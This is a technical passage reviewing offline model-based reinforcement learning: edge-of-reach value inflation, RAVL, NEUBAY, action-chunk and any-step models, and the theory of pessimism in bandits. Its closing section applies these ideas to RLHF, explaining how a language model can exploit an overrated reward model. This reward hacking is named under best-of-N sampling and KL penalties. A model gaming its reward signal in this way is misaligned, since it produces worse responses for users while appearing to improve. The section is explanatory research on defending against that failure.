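Performance improved for about 25 epochs. The policy then began to move toward states it had not visited, whose values happened to be too high. From about epoch 160, it was reaching edge-of-reach states, the values grew without limit, and performance collapsed. The final policy moved toward an arbitrary edge-of-reach state regardless of the rewards.

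They then repeated the training with the correct values inserted only at edge-of-reach states. This affected only 0.4% of the states sampled during training, yet the policy succeeded. The experiment is the most direct evidence for the hypothesis because it changes only the suspected cause. But it used a toy problem, and there is no equivalent test on the D4RL robots, where the correct values are harder to obtain.

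### RAVL: pessimism about values

An agent can't look up the correct values in practice, but it can make sure that unknown values are low. Reach-Aware Value Learning (RAVL), the method that Sims and colleagues propose, removes the penalty on model uncertainty and trains an ensemble of N critics towards

r + γ minᵢ Qᵢ(s', π(s')).

The critics' estimates should be close together at states on which they have all trained and spread out at states on which none of them has. If ten critics give state 4 values ranging from −5 to 20, the target uses −5, so training does not steer the policy there. SAC already takes the lower of two estimates, but this is a weak safeguard. If the estimates are normally distributed, the lower of two is on average 0.56 standard deviations below the mean, while the lowest of ten is 1.54 below. RAVL uses ten critics on every dataset except hopper-medium-expert, where it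 uses thirty, and adds a term that keeps them from becoming too similar.

RAVL takes its critics and the extra term from EDAC, a model-free offline algorithm. In EDAC, taking the minimum over the critics lowers the value of any action that differs much from the logged ones. RAVL also trains the critics on actions the current policy has tried in the model, so the minimum mainly lowers values at states the rollouts don't reach. This leaves the policy freer to depart from the behaviour policy. On halfcheetah-medium, for example, RAVL scored 78.7 and EDAC 65.9.

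With the true dynamics, RAVL averaged 96.0 on the nine datasets where the unprotected version averaged 38.5. With learned models, it averaged 77.3 on all twelve D4RL datasets, compared with 80.0 for MOBILE, 76.0 for EDAC and 70.3 for a retuned MOPO. RAVL's rollouts lasted only one or five steps, so longer rollouts can't explain its success. EDAC uses no model but scored only 1.3 points lower, so on these datasets pessimism about values accounts for much of the performance, and the model adds little on average.

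The chain of states also shows a drawback of RAVL. RAVL would avoid state 4 even if it really did hold a large reward. Its critics' value estimates differ there because the rollouts stopped, even if the model could have predicted what comes next.

### How much of the problem was ever model error?

Sims and colleagues claim that earlier penalties worked mainly because they accidentally suppressed the edge-of-reach problem. Model uncertainty tends to be higher far from the data, where edge-of-reach states also tend to be. A penalty on the action that leads to such a state lowers the target and can offset an inflated value, even if the model's prediction was accurate.

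RAVL's score is the best evidence on D4RL that cutting rollouts short creates errors of its own. RAVL did almost as well as MOBILE without penalizing model uncertainty. However, a model error can also send a rollout to a strange state on which the critics disagree, and taking the minimum of their estimates would then protect against the model error too. RAVL's success therefore doesn't fully separate the effect of short rollouts from that of model error.

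The more direct evidence is weaker. Sims and colleagues measured the correlation between MOPO's penalty and the disagreement among RAVL's critics, and found 0.49 on hopper-mixed, 0.43 on walker2d-medium-expert and 0.27 on halfcheetah-medium. In a linear fit, one quantity would explain 7% to 24% of the variation in the other. Both also tend to rise with distance from the data, so they would correlate somewhat whatever the penalty's actual effect.

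The edge-of-reach problem may also help explain MOPO's poor score on hopper-medium-expert, since inflated values at the ends of its five-step rollouts could have kept training from finding the best penalised policy. Lu and colleagues later raised that score with a larger penalty and longer rollouts, both of which would reduce such inflation. Both changes would also be sensible responses to other problems, so the higher score is weak evidence at best for this explanation.

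Model error still matters elsewhere, as the weakly penalised policies for the ANYmal D robot showed. Sims and colleagues themselves kept an uncertainty penalty when they tested RAVL on V-D4RL, a benchmark in which the agent sees only images, because RAVL performed better with it. RAVL averaged 37.6 and the method it was built on averaged 35.5, a small difference given the variation between seeds.

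Sims and colleagues accept that model errors and edge-of-reach problems can occur together, and they attribute the dominance of edge-of-reach effects on D4RL to the accuracy of the models there. Their claim is most convincing when limited to accurate models. When a model is accurate for a few steps, most of the error comes from the estimated value of the rollout's last state, but an agent with a less accurate model needs protection from both problems.

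### Making the final value matter less

RAVL lowers the value at the end of a rollout. Another way to limit the damage is to move the end further away. The first state of a k-step rollout has the value

r₀ + γr₁ + ⋯ + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ₋₁ + γᵏQ(sₖ, π(sₖ)),

so an error in the final value counts with weight γᵏ. At γ = 0.99 this is 0.95 for 5 steps, 0.53 for 64 and 0.007 for 500. States near the end of the rollout still feel the error almost in full. Averaged over all the states that the critic trains on, the weight is about 0.97 for a 5-step rollout and 0.20 for a 500-step one, which is still a large reduction.

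*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* turns this into a bound. If the final value is wrong by ε, and each of the critic's updates along the rollout leaves an error of at most δ, the value of the first state is wrong by at most

δ(1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ) + γᵏε.

Longer rollouts lower this bound only if ε is greater than δ/(1 − γ), which is 100δ at γ = 0.99. With δ = 1, going from 5 steps to 500 lowers the bound from about 956 to 106 if ε = 1,000, but raises it from about 14 to 99 if ε = 10. Long rollouts therefore help when the final values are badly wrong, like the exploding ones on Walker2d. The bound measures errors relative to the policy's value in the model, not in the real environment, so it leaves out the model's own mistakes, which have to be controlled separately.

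### NEUBAY's long rollouts

The same paper introduces NEUBAY, an offline algorithm with long rollouts and no uncertainty penalty. It trains an ensemble of 100 networks, treats each as a possible version of the real environment, and trains the agent to do well on average across them. Each rollout uses a single network throughout, whereas MBPO switches between networks at every step. The actor and critic use a recurrent network to take in the whole history of the episode, so the agent can infer from past outcomes which version of the environment it is in. After deployment, the agent can try something unfamiliar and adjust to the result.

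NEUBAY stops a rollout when the disagreement between the networks' average predictions exceeds a threshold. The threshold is a chosen quantile, ζ, of the disagreement across all state-action pairs in the dataset. With ζ = 1, it is the largest disagreement in the data. A rollout also stops if the episode ends or reaches its maximum length. MACURA uses a similar rule, but also stops rollouts after ten steps.

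A small change in ζ can greatly change how long rollouts last. Suppose disagreement had the same distribution on imagined pairs as on logged ones, and each step were independent of the last. With ζ = 0.9, one step in ten would exceed the threshold, so rollouts would last about ten steps on average, compared with about a hundred for ζ = 0.99.

A stopping rule is little use if the model's predictions diverge almost immediately, so NEUBAY also adds layer normalisation to its networks. This rescales the internal features computed for each input so that their overall size is fixed. With d features and output weights W, the predicted change in the state can't exceed √d‖W‖ in one step, or k√d‖W‖ in k steps, so the limit grows only in proportion to the number of steps. The predictions can still be wrong, but this limits how large their errors can get. On halfcheetah-medium-expert, predictions without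 layer normalisation diverged after around ten steps, while those with it stayed bounded.

In 21 of the 23 datasets whose episodes can last 1,000 steps, the 75th percentile of rollout length at ζ = 1 was between 64 and 512 steps, and the longest rollout lasted between 256 and 1,000. To test whether length mattered, the NEUBAY team lowered the threshold and kept the other settings the same. The table gives average scores. NeoRL uses the same three robots as D4RL but with narrower data. The last two rows leave out tasks on which NEUBAY scored zero.

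| Benchmark | ζ = 1 | ζ = 0.999 | ζ = 0.99 | ζ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL walking robots | 80.1 | 69.6 | 45.1 | 22.5 |
| NeoRL walking robots | 64.7 | 58.8 | 36.3 | 16.7 |
| D4RL robot hand | 42.2 | 17.8 | 16.0 | 1.9 |
| D4RL mazes with a four-legged robot | 43.2 | 35.8 | 38.4 | 32.7 |

The strictest limit on model uncertainty, ζ = 0.9, produced the shortest rollouts. At that setting, scores fell to 5 or below on 16 datasets and the critic's values were far too high, contrary to the usual reasoning that shorter rollouts are safer. This result, from a very different algorithm, supports the argument of Sims and colleagues. The comparison somewhat favours long rollouts, because the learning rate and the share of real data had been tuned for ζ = 1, but the drop on the walking robots is too steep and regular for tuning to explain most of it.

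The ablation tests short rollouts without any pessimism, so it doesn't show that long rollouts beat short ones that have a penalty or cautious critics. NEUBAY's average of 80.1 on the D4RL robot tasks is almost the same as MOBILE's 80.0 and below the 83.6 of VIPO, the best method in the comparison. Like most of the methods it was compared with, NEUBAY had two settings chosen for each dataset by performance in the real environment.

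The agent's memory contributed less on these robots. An agent that saw only the current state averaged 75.8 on D4RL. On NeoRL it scored 66.8, slightly better than NEUBAY. In the mazes, however, removing memory lowered the score from 43.2 to 1.3.

### Predicting ten actions at once

NEUBAY's networks still predict one step at a time, and each prediction becomes the input to the next. *Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2025) uses fewer predictions to cover the same number of steps. Its model takes a state and a sequence of ten actions, called an action chunk, and directly predicts the state ten steps later and the discounted reward earned on the way. Ten predictions therefore make a 100-step rollout. At γ = 0.99, the value at the end of that rollout has a weight of 0.37 in the value of the first state.

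The algorithm, MAC, protects against unfamiliar actions much as BCQ does, but its candidates are whole action chunks generated by a flow model. Park and colleagues therefore use no uncertainty penalty, because they argue that the dynamics model only has to predict the outcomes of chunks like those in the data. This only partly removes the risk, since a familiar chunk can still start from an unfamiliar imagined state.

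One experiment measured prediction errors along 100-step logged trajectories in a simulated puzzle task, for chunks of 1, 5, 10 and 25 actions. The single-step model's errors diverged, and longer chunks reduced them substantially. But the longest chunks did not produce the best policies. An agent that commits to 25 actions has to predict their combined outcome without any feedback along the way, which is harder, and presumably harder still when outcomes are random.

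Their main tests use versions of OGBench tasks with datasets of up to 100 million transitions. In the hardest tasks, the agent needs 700 to 3,000 steps to reach its goal. The last column gives the best score among three model-free methods.

| Task | MOPO | MAC | Best model-free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two cubes | 25 | 100 | 95 |
| Eight cubes | 0 | 30 | 19 |
| 3×3 puzzle | 19 | 100 | 100 |
| 4×5 puzzle | 0 | 99 | 91 |
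| Medium maze, humanoid robot | 27 | 36 | 98 |
| Giant maze, humanoid robot | 0 | 0 | 82 |

On the eight-cube task, none of the earlier model-based methods scored above zero, and neither did MAC when its chunks contained a single action. Chunks were not enough by themselves, since F-MPC, which also has an action-chunk model but uses it to plan instead of to train a value function, scored zero on the eight cubes and the 4×5 puzzle. In a separate test on all five tasks, the full version of MAC scored 100 on two, but it scored 2 or less on every task when Park and colleagues replaced its flow policy with a normal distribution.

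MAC still has edge-of-reach states. As in the short chain, its value function trains on every state in the rollout except the last. But the last state is now 100 steps from the data and ten steps after the nearest trained state, so its value enters even that state's target with a weight of 0.90 instead of 0.99. Choosing among imitated actions also limits the policy's ability to steer towards states whose values are overestimated.

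### Full episodes with an any-step model

*ADM-v2* (Lin, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) uses rollouts that cover full episodes, which last up to 1,000 steps on the D4RL robots. Its model encodes a starting state as a hidden vector and updates this vector with one action at a time. From the vector, it can predict the state and reward after any number of actions up to a maximum, m. A predicted state is fed back into the model as a new starting point only after m actions. With m = 5, this would happen about 200 times in a 1,000-step rollout, whereas a single-step model does it at every step. Unlike in MAC, the agent can still choose each action in response to the latest predicted state.

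The same design provides an uncertainty estimate without an ensemble. The model can predict the next state from the current state and action, or from the previous state and the two actions taken since, and so on up to m steps back. If these predictions differ, at least some of them are wrong. ADM-v2 measures the spread across the predictions, including the spread within each predicted distribution, and subtracts a multiple of it from the Bellman target. It therefore combines long rollouts with an uncertainty penalty.

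Lin and colleagues also prove a bound on the gap between a policy's return in the model and its real return. Leaving aside the terms for changes in the policy, the gap is at most

2γr_max δ_max / [(1 − γ)(1 − γᵐ)],

where δ_max is the largest average error of any direct prediction from one to m steps ahead. With m = 1 this is the same as MBPO's bound for full rollouts. With m = 5 and γ = 0.99, the any-step bound is the tighter of the two as long as δ_max is less than 4.9 times the single-step error. Lin and colleagues report that their model meets this kind of condition in practice. But the bound is still very loose: with rewards of at most 1 and δ_max = 0.01, it allows a gap of about 40 for m = 5, compared with 198 for a single-step model with the same error.

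In Lin and colleagues' experiments, policies trained on full-length rollouts in ADM-v2 achieved the best results yet on D4RL and NeoRL, while other models did worse at that length because their errors built up. An earlier any-step method, ADMPO, averaged 81.0 on D4RL with rollouts of up to 50 steps. With full-length rollouts, one can also estimate a policy's return by adding up predicted rewards, without a critic. Lin and colleagues found this more accurate than other ways of evaluating policies offline. It might therefore help with choosing a penalty weight, though it would still overestimate the return of a policy that exploits the model.

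### When short rollouts are still better

MBPO's online results still hold despite this. Short rollouts do little harm to an agent that keeps collecting data, and they avoid most of the accumulated model error.

Offline, the right rollout length depends on what other safeguards the agent has. RAVL shows that one to five steps can be enough if the critics' value estimates are pessimistic for states they haven't trained on. It came within three points of NEUBAY on D4RL with an ordinary ensemble and no recurrent agent, and it doesn't need predictions that stay accurate for hundreds of steps. Short rollouts should also do well when the data cover the surrounding states, because the value estimate at the end of the rollout is then roughly right. This is the case where ε is less than 100δ in the bound above.

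Long rollouts are riskier if nothing stops or penalises them when the model goes wrong. According to *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, long rollouts helped most in tests of ADM-v2 when penalties were strong, and very long ones could reduce performance when the penalty was light. Consistent with this, Lu and colleagues' search paired its longest rollouts on Hopper with its largest penalties. NEUBAY can do without a penalty only because it ends a rollout once the networks disagree more than they do anywhere in the data. This check doesn't catch an error that all the networks share, so the rollout continues in that case.

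Sudden contacts are a particular problem because a foot that lands slightly early can change the rest of the motion. Park and colleagues attribute MAC's failure with the humanoid robot to such contacts. In the giant maze, every model-based method they tried scored zero, including MOPO, which normally uses short rollouts. The model-free method n-SAC+BC scored 82 there. It adds up the rewards from several logged steps before it uses a value estimate. This also gives the final value less weight, but the steps come from real trajectories, so no model error can build up.

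## When is pessimism the right rule, and what does it cost?

BCQ, MOPO and RAVL all give up some possible reward to avoid relying on estimates based on little data. Choosing a policy this way, by a low estimate of its return, is called pessimism. Its benefits and drawbacks are easiest to see in a bandit, a problem with a single state in which each action, or "arm", gives a random reward and has no later consequences.

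### A thousand pulls against one

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1. The dataset holds 1,000 pulls of arm A, with an average reward of 0.5, and one pull of arm B, which paid 1. An agent that compares averages picks B. A pessimistic agent compares lower confidence bounds instead. By Hoeffding's inequality, a 95% confidence interval after n pulls is the average plus or minus

√[ln(2/0.05) / (2n)].

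This is 0.04 for A and 1.36 for B. The lower bounds are therefore about 0.46 and −0.36, and the pessimistic agent picks A. B's bound is below the lowest possible reward, so one pull gives almost no information about B.

Whether A is the better choice depends on B's true mean reward. If B returns 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, choosing it loses 0.25 on average compared with A. If B's true mean is 0.9, refusing it loses 0.4. Seven pulls of B that all returned 1 would raise its lower bound above A's, and a B with a mean of 0.25 would produce such a run only about once in 16,000 tries. But an offline agent can't collect more pulls, so it has to decide from the one it has.

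More data don't necessarily help an agent that picks the arm with the highest average reward in its dataset. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021) prove in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* that for any dataset size from 500 upwards, there is a bandit in which the best arm supplies about 91% of the data and this agent still earns nearly 0.3 less than the best arm on average. Even a large dataset can contain only one or two pulls of a bad arm, and a lucky pull can then give that arm a higher average than the best arm, whose average is well measured.

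Their pessimistic rule subtracts √[ln(2m/δ) / (2n)] from each average, where m is the number of arms. The extra factor m makes all the intervals hold at once with probability 1 − δ. With δ = 0.05, the lower bounds in the example become 0.45 and −0.48, and the choice stays the same.

### How much do the data have to cover?

The theory of pessimism depends on a number called the coverage coefficient. Let d(s, a) be the share of its time, discounted by γ, that a policy π spends on state-action pair (s, a), and let μ(s, a) be that pair's share of the data distribution. The coverage coefficient C of the policy is the smallest number for which

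d(s, a) / μ(s, a) ≤ C

at every pair. It equals 1 if the data come from the policy itself, and it is infinite if the policy ever uses a pair that the data-collecting process never visits. In the bandit, if the logged frequencies match the data distribution, C is 1.001 for always choosing A and 1,001 for always choosing B.

The coverage coefficient can be very large even when every action is common. Suppose a task takes ten correct choices in a row, and any mistake leads to a dead end. A behaviour policy that makes each choice correctly half the time completes the sequence in one episode out of 1,024. The correct policy then has a coverage coefficient of 1,024, although half the episodes begin with the correct choice.

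Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, their rule falls short of any fixed arm by at most

2√[C ln(2m/δ) / N],

where C is that arm's coverage coefficient and N is the size of the dataset, provided N is at least 8C ln(1/δ). In the example, the agent's choice is at most 0.13 worse than A. For B, the dataset is too small for the bound to apply, so the agent could be missing an excellent arm. This is the general form of the guarantee for pessimism: the agent competes with every policy that the data cover well, and the guarantee is empty for the rest.

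Earlier theory mostly required the data to cover every policy, including bad ones. To see why pessimism removes this requirement, it helps to split up the loss. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, write it as the sum of three parts:

1. The amount by which the agent overestimates the policy it chose, which they call spurious correlation.
2. The amount by which it underestimates the best policy.
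3. The estimated value of the best policy minus that of the chosen one, which is never positive if the agent picks the highest estimate.

Suppose B's true mean is 0.25 and A's is exactly 0.5. An agent that picks B by its average overestimates B by 0.75, makes no error about A, and has a third term of 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. The total is 0.25, which is the expected reward lost by choosing B. The loss comes from the first term, the overestimate of B, which arises because the agent uses the same data to estimate the arms and to choose between them. If the estimates are lower bounds, the first term can't be positive, so only underestimating the best policy can add to the loss.

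Jin and colleagues extend this to problems with H steps. Their algorithm, pessimistic value iteration, starts at the last step and works backwards. At each state-action pair it estimates the reward plus the value of the next state and subtracts a penalty Γ, then picks the action with the highest result. If Γ is at least as large as the estimation error everywhere, the loss is at most

2 Σ E*[Γ(s, a)],

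where the sum runs over the H steps and E* is the average over the states and actions that the optimal policy visits in the real environment. Uncertainty anywhere else has no effect on the bound. MOPO's Theorem 4.4 has the same form but adds up the error over the states that the comparison policy visits in the model.

A valid Γ is available when rewards and transition probabilities are linear in a known set of features. In a bandit with one feature per arm, it reduces to a constant divided by √(n + 1), much like the Hoeffding penalty. Jin and colleagues prove that no algorithm can have a much better worst-case guarantee in linear problems, apart from factors that depend on the number of features and steps. For neural networks, however, no known error estimate is reliably large enough.

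The algorithm in *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage* (Uehara and Sun, 2021) needs no error estimate at each state-action pair. It keeps the dynamics models that fit the data almost as well as the best-fitting one, scores each policy by its lowest return across these models, and chooses the policy with the highest score. As with RAMBO, a policy's score is a lower bound on its true return if the true dynamics are among the models kept. The chosen policy's true return is then at least its own score, which is at least the score of any other policy. It therefore falls short of another policy's true return by at most the error in that other policy's score.

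Uehara and Sun also use a less strict coverage coefficient. For each candidate model, they divide its average squared error where the comparison policy goes by its average squared error on the data, and they take the largest ratio, which is never larger than C and can be far smaller. For instance, if the only unknown in a robot's dynamics is a friction constant, data from walking may determine it well enough to predict running, even though the data contain no running. The guarantee requires the candidate models to include the true one, so it fails if friction changes with speed and no candidate allows for that.

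These results explain why pessimism can work, but the guarantees require a discouraging amount of data. For problems with S states, Rashidinejad and colleagues give an upper bound on the loss that grows as √[SC / ((1 − γ)⁵N)]. With 100 states, C = 2, γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the highest possible return is 100, and reducing the bound to 1 takes about two trillion samples. They also prove that no algorithm can guarantee a loss of 1 with fewer than about 100 million samples. Both figures ignore constant factors, and the first also ignores logarithmic factors. Practical algorithms do well with a million transitions, presumably because benchmark tasks are much easier than the worst case.

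### When imitation needs fewer data

Pessimism is not always the best way to use good data. If the best arm makes up more than half of the data distribution, an agent can find it by choosing the most common arm and ignoring the rewards. If the best arm's share is 80% and the dataset has 100 pulls, a bound from Rashidinejad and colleagues limits the expected loss of this rule to about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. The bound for the pessimistic rule shrinks only as 1/√N, where N is the number of pulls.

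They also prove that no single setting of δ makes the pessimistic rule match the best possible rate both when the best arm dominates the data and when it doesn't. If the data are known to come from an expert, the algorithm should use that information. This is consistent with BCQ's results on expert data, where cloning did better than BCQ.

The conflict disappears when there are at least two states and actions don't affect which state comes next. The pessimistic rule's loss then scales, up to logarithmic factors, as √[S(C − 1)/N] + S/N. As C approaches 1, only the S/N term remains, and the agent learns as fast as it would by cloning, even if the data aren't labeled as expert. Rashidinejad and colleagues conjecture that pessimism adapts in the same way in full sequential problems, but their general proof leaves a gap for data that are nearly expert.

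### Is pessimism better than optimism?

In *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2021), the case for pessimism looks weaker. The paper compares rules that choose the arm with the highest value of

average reward + α/√n.

A negative α makes the rule pessimistic, α = 0 compares plain averages, and a positive α makes it optimistic. For any fixed numbers of pulls, the worst-case loss is of order 1/√n, where n is the number of pulls of the least-pulled arm, and every α within a wide range comes within a logarithmic factor of the best possible. In the two-armed example, one arm has only one pull, so the worst-case loss is large whichever rule the agent uses.

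This seems to contradict the proof that an agent comparing averages can fail where a pessimistic one succeeds, but the two results take the worst case over different sets of problems. Rashidinejad and colleagues consider only problems in which the data cover the best arm to a given degree. Xiao and colleagues allow the best arm to be the one with the fewest pulls, in which case pessimism about rare arms is as likely to hurt as to help. The case for pessimism therefore depends on believing that whoever collected the data was already making nearly good choices.

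That belief is often reasonable. Xiao and colleagues point out that the pessimistic rule does well as soon as the data contain many pulls of one good arm. The optimistic rule needs many pulls of all the arms that are worse than some good one, so that it can rule them out. If m of k arms have been pulled very often, the others once each, and chance alone decided which, the pessimistic rule has the better upper bound on its loss with probability at least

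1 − m!(k − m)!/k!.

For five of ten arms this is 99.6%, but for one of two arms it is 50%. In simulations with 100 arms, pessimism won when the behaviour policy mostly pulled the best arm or a nearly best one. Optimism won when the behaviour policy had pulled a group of nearly best arms only a few times and the rest more often. A company with years of data from a failing strategy may be in the second situation.

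Xiao and colleagues also show that no offline rule can be near-optimal on every individual problem. For any rule that does as well as possible on one problem, there is another problem on which its loss is arbitrarily many times larger than necessary. The pessimistic rule is optimal under a criterion they propose, which weights each problem by how hard it is to predict the best arm's value from the data. But this criterion again discounts the loss from missing a good arm about which the agent has little information.

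### Good scores from wrong rewards

If pessimistic agents do well partly because of how people collect data, a high benchmark score does not necessarily show that an agent has learned much from its rewards. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* tests this by training ATAC, a pessimistic algorithm, on D4RL's Hopper datasets after replacing the rewards with zeros, random numbers, or the negatives of the true rewards. The resulting policies often performed much better than both the behaviour policy and a cloned one, and sometimes better than policies trained on the true rewards. They also kept the robot upright for longer.

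A pessimistic agent gives a low value to anything outside the data, so it prefers trajectories that it can continue without leaving the data. In Hopper, an episode ends when the robot falls, so the long trajectories are the ones in which it stayed upright. An agent that only tries to stay within the data will therefore learn to hop.

For example, suppose a misleading reward gives −0.5 at every step, and the agent assumes the lowest possible reward, −1, for every step after its data run out. With γ = 0.99, a trajectory that ends in a fall after 50 steps is worth about −80, while one that continues for 1,000 steps is worth about −50. The agent therefore prefers to stay up, even though the reward penalizes every step.

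Pessimism can lead an agent to the intended behavior even when the rewards are wrong, an effect that cloning doesn't have. In one grid world, the agent should reach a key and avoid lava, and data collection stopped any trajectory that touched the lava. A pessimistic agent reached the key with all three kinds of wrong reward, because the longest trajectories were those that reached the key and stayed there. A cloned policy failed because it copied the bad moves in the data along with the good ones.

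*Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* proves that a sufficiently pessimistic agent approximately maximises whatever reward it is given, subject to staying within the data over the long term. If every policy that stays within the data is good, the reward hardly matters. The paper calls such data positively biased. The theory also covers MOPO and MOReL if they are pessimistic enough, but the experiments only test algorithms that don't train in a learned dynamics model (ATAC, PSPI, IQL, CQL and Decision Transformer).

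An agent can perform well if either its rewards are right or its data are positively biased, and it tends to stay safe if the data contain only safe states. For the same reason, data that favour bad behaviour can lead to a bad policy even with correct rewards. Broader data allow a better policy when the rewards are right, but they also leave more room for wrong rewards to mislead the agent.

This also affects how to interpret benchmark results. The paper proposes training each algorithm with both true and wrong rewards, then comparing the results to measure how much the agent gained from the rewards. None of the D4RL comparisons of BCQ, MOPO and their successors described above includes this check. The objection applies less to MOPO's result on halfcheetah-jump, because the data came from an agent that was learning to run, and MOPO scored well above the best logged episode.

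### An arm that nobody pulled

Pessimism loses the most reward when the best action is missing from the data. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, which introduced NEUBAY, illustrates this with a two-armed bandit. The dataset contains only pulls of the first arm, which gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5. In an ensemble of reward models trained on these data, predictions are close together for the first arm and vary about ten times as much for the second. If the penalty on this variation is large enough, the agent chooses the first arm in all 100 pulls after deployment, whatever reward the second arm gives.

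NEUBAY takes a Bayesian approach, maximising the average return over the ensemble instead of penalising disagreement. Its policy can use earlier outcomes, so the best plan is to test the second arm and then keep whichever arm seems better. In the experiment, NEUBAY did slightly worse than the penalised agent when the second arm was worse, and clearly better when that arm was better.

Testing the second arm can gain the agent much more than it can lose. If the arm gives a reward of 1 on only 20% of pulls and the agent abandons it after ten, the agent loses 3 points out of an expected 50. If the arm gives a reward of 1 on 80% of pulls and the agent stays with it, the agent gains 30 points. With only one pull, the agent couldn't use what it learned, and the possible gain and loss would both be 0.3 points. Testing is worthwhile because many decisions follow it, so only an agent that can change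 its behaviour after deployment benefits.

Uehara and Sun prove that an algorithm can learn a nearly optimal policy under partial coverage without an explicit penalty. The algorithm repeatedly draws a model from the posterior distribution, which gives each model's probability after seeing the data, and improves the policy a little in that model. But the guarantee is an average over environments weighted by their prior probability, so it guarantees little about performance in an environment whose prior probability is very low.

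### When testing is unsafe

Testing carries little risk in the bandit because a bad pull loses at most one point. Suppose instead that each pull of the unlogged arm has a 5% chance of destroying the robot. Ten test pulls would then have about a 40% chance of destroying it, which would make the knowledge gained useless. An untested drug dose poses a similar problem because it could harm the patient, and the harm may appear too late for the agent to change the treatment.

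A Bayesian agent would avoid such an arm if its models gave enough probability to a disaster. But networks trained on safe data have no examples of one, and their predictions may differ only in how good the ordinary outcome will be. Averaging those predictions then misses the risk of disaster. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* suggests bringing back uncertainty penalties in safety-critical settings. A penalty doesn't guarantee safety either, since it depends on the same networks, but it does lower the arm's estimated value when their predictions differ.

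Testing is easier to justify when mistakes are small and reversible, feedback is quick, and the agent will make many similar decisions. If people can supervise a few trials of the new action before deployment, they can collect the missing data without leaving the decision to the agent.

### Results by data quality and coverage

The same paper compares NEUBAY with other methods on 33 datasets and groups the results by data quality and coverage. It counts a method among the best if the method's score is the highest or statistically similar to the highest.

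| Type of data | Datasets | NEUBAY among the best |
|---|---|---|
| Low quality | 11 | 5 |
| Medium quality, moderate coverage | 7 | 5 |
| Medium quality, narrow coverage | 15 | 3 |

NEUBAY did relatively well on low-quality data, as expected from the bandit, and better still on medium-quality data with moderate coverage. It did worst on narrow data, where the ensemble must infer more of the environment from fewer examples. It had the highest average score on seven datasets, and its lead was statistically significant on three of them. The best conservative method had a higher average than NEUBAY on NeoRL (73.3 to 64.7) and on the robot-ant mazes (64.9 to 28.8).

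NEUBAY's advantage on low-quality data may come mostly from having no penalty and using long rollouts. These results don't show that agents benefited from testing unfamiliar actions. On the walking robots, a version without memory, which can't remember the result of a test, did nearly as well as the full version or slightly better.

A more direct comparison adds a penalty to NEUBAY and keeps its other settings. The penalty is λ times the ensemble's disagreement, divided by the average disagreement on the dataset. The last two rows again leave out tasks on which NEUBAY scored zero.

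| Benchmark | λ = 0 | λ = 0.04 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 1 | λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL walking robots | 80.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |
| NeoRL walking robots | 64.7 | 61.5 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 |
| D4RL robot hand | 42.2 | 33.7 | 34.2 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
| D4RL mazes with a four-legged robot | 43.2 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 12.0 |

Light penalties barely changed the average score on the D4RL walking robots but lowered it on the other three benchmarks, most of all in the mazes. Heavy penalties lowered the average on all four. They also significantly lowered scores on six of eight low-quality datasets, but hardly affected the medium-expert datasets. The comparison is biased towards using no penalty (λ = 0), because the other settings had been tuned for that case in the real environment.

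Some individual datasets gained much more than the averages suggest. With a suitable penalty, the score on hopper-medium rose from 54.2 to 105.8, and on hopper-random from 24.5 to 48.2. The hopper-random data is low quality, so the bandit argument predicts that a penalty should hurt there. Narrow coverage doesn't reliably predict the effect either, since among datasets with narrow coverage, penalties raised the score on hopper-medium but ruined the scores in the mazes. The best λ also differed between the datasets that gained. Data quality and coverage are therefore a rough guide to whether to be pessimistic, but they don't determine how pessimistic to be.

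### When the learned model is a reward model

Language models can exploit a learned model too. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, developers train a reward model to predict which response people prefer, and the language model learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. There are no dynamics to learn, since an action only adds text. But the reward model is trained on a tiny share of all possible responses and may badly overrate some of the others.

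The usual defence is a KL penalty, the same kind of behaviour regularisation that BRAC uses for robots. If π₀ is the language model before this training and r̂ the predicted reward, the policy that maximises the average of r̂ minus β times the KL divergence gives each response y a probability proportional to

π₀(y) · exp[r̂(y)/β].

Suppose π₀ produces one nonsensical response once in a million times, the reward model scores it 20 by mistake, and every other response scores 0. With β = 1, the mistake multiplies the response's weight by about 485 million, so the new policy produces it 99.8% of the time. The KL penalty for always giving this response is only ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8, which is less than the 20 points the policy appears to gain.

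Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that KL is too weak a measure of uncertainty for this reason. Their algorithm, χPO, adds a penalty on the χ² divergence, which is the average over the policy's responses of π(y)/π₀(y), the ratio in the coverage coefficient, minus 1. For a policy that always gives the nonsensical response, the divergence is nearly a million. With a χ² penalty alone and β = 1, the best policy would raise the response's probability from 1 in a million to only 11 in a million. They prove that χPO competes with any policy that the data cover, as pessimistic algorithms do in control problems. It also shares their drawback, because it would limit the probability of an excellent response that is just as rare.

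Another common method, best-of-N, samples N responses from π₀ and returns the one with the highest predicted reward, much as BCQ chooses among its candidates. The nonsensical response has a 0.1% chance of appearing in 1,000 samples and a 63% chance of appearing in a million. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that a well-chosen N can be optimal under strict coverage conditions, but that a large N leads to reward hacking, where the predicted reward rises while real quality falls. The paper's alternative applies a pessimistic penalty through rejection sampling, and its guarantee does not get worse as N grows.

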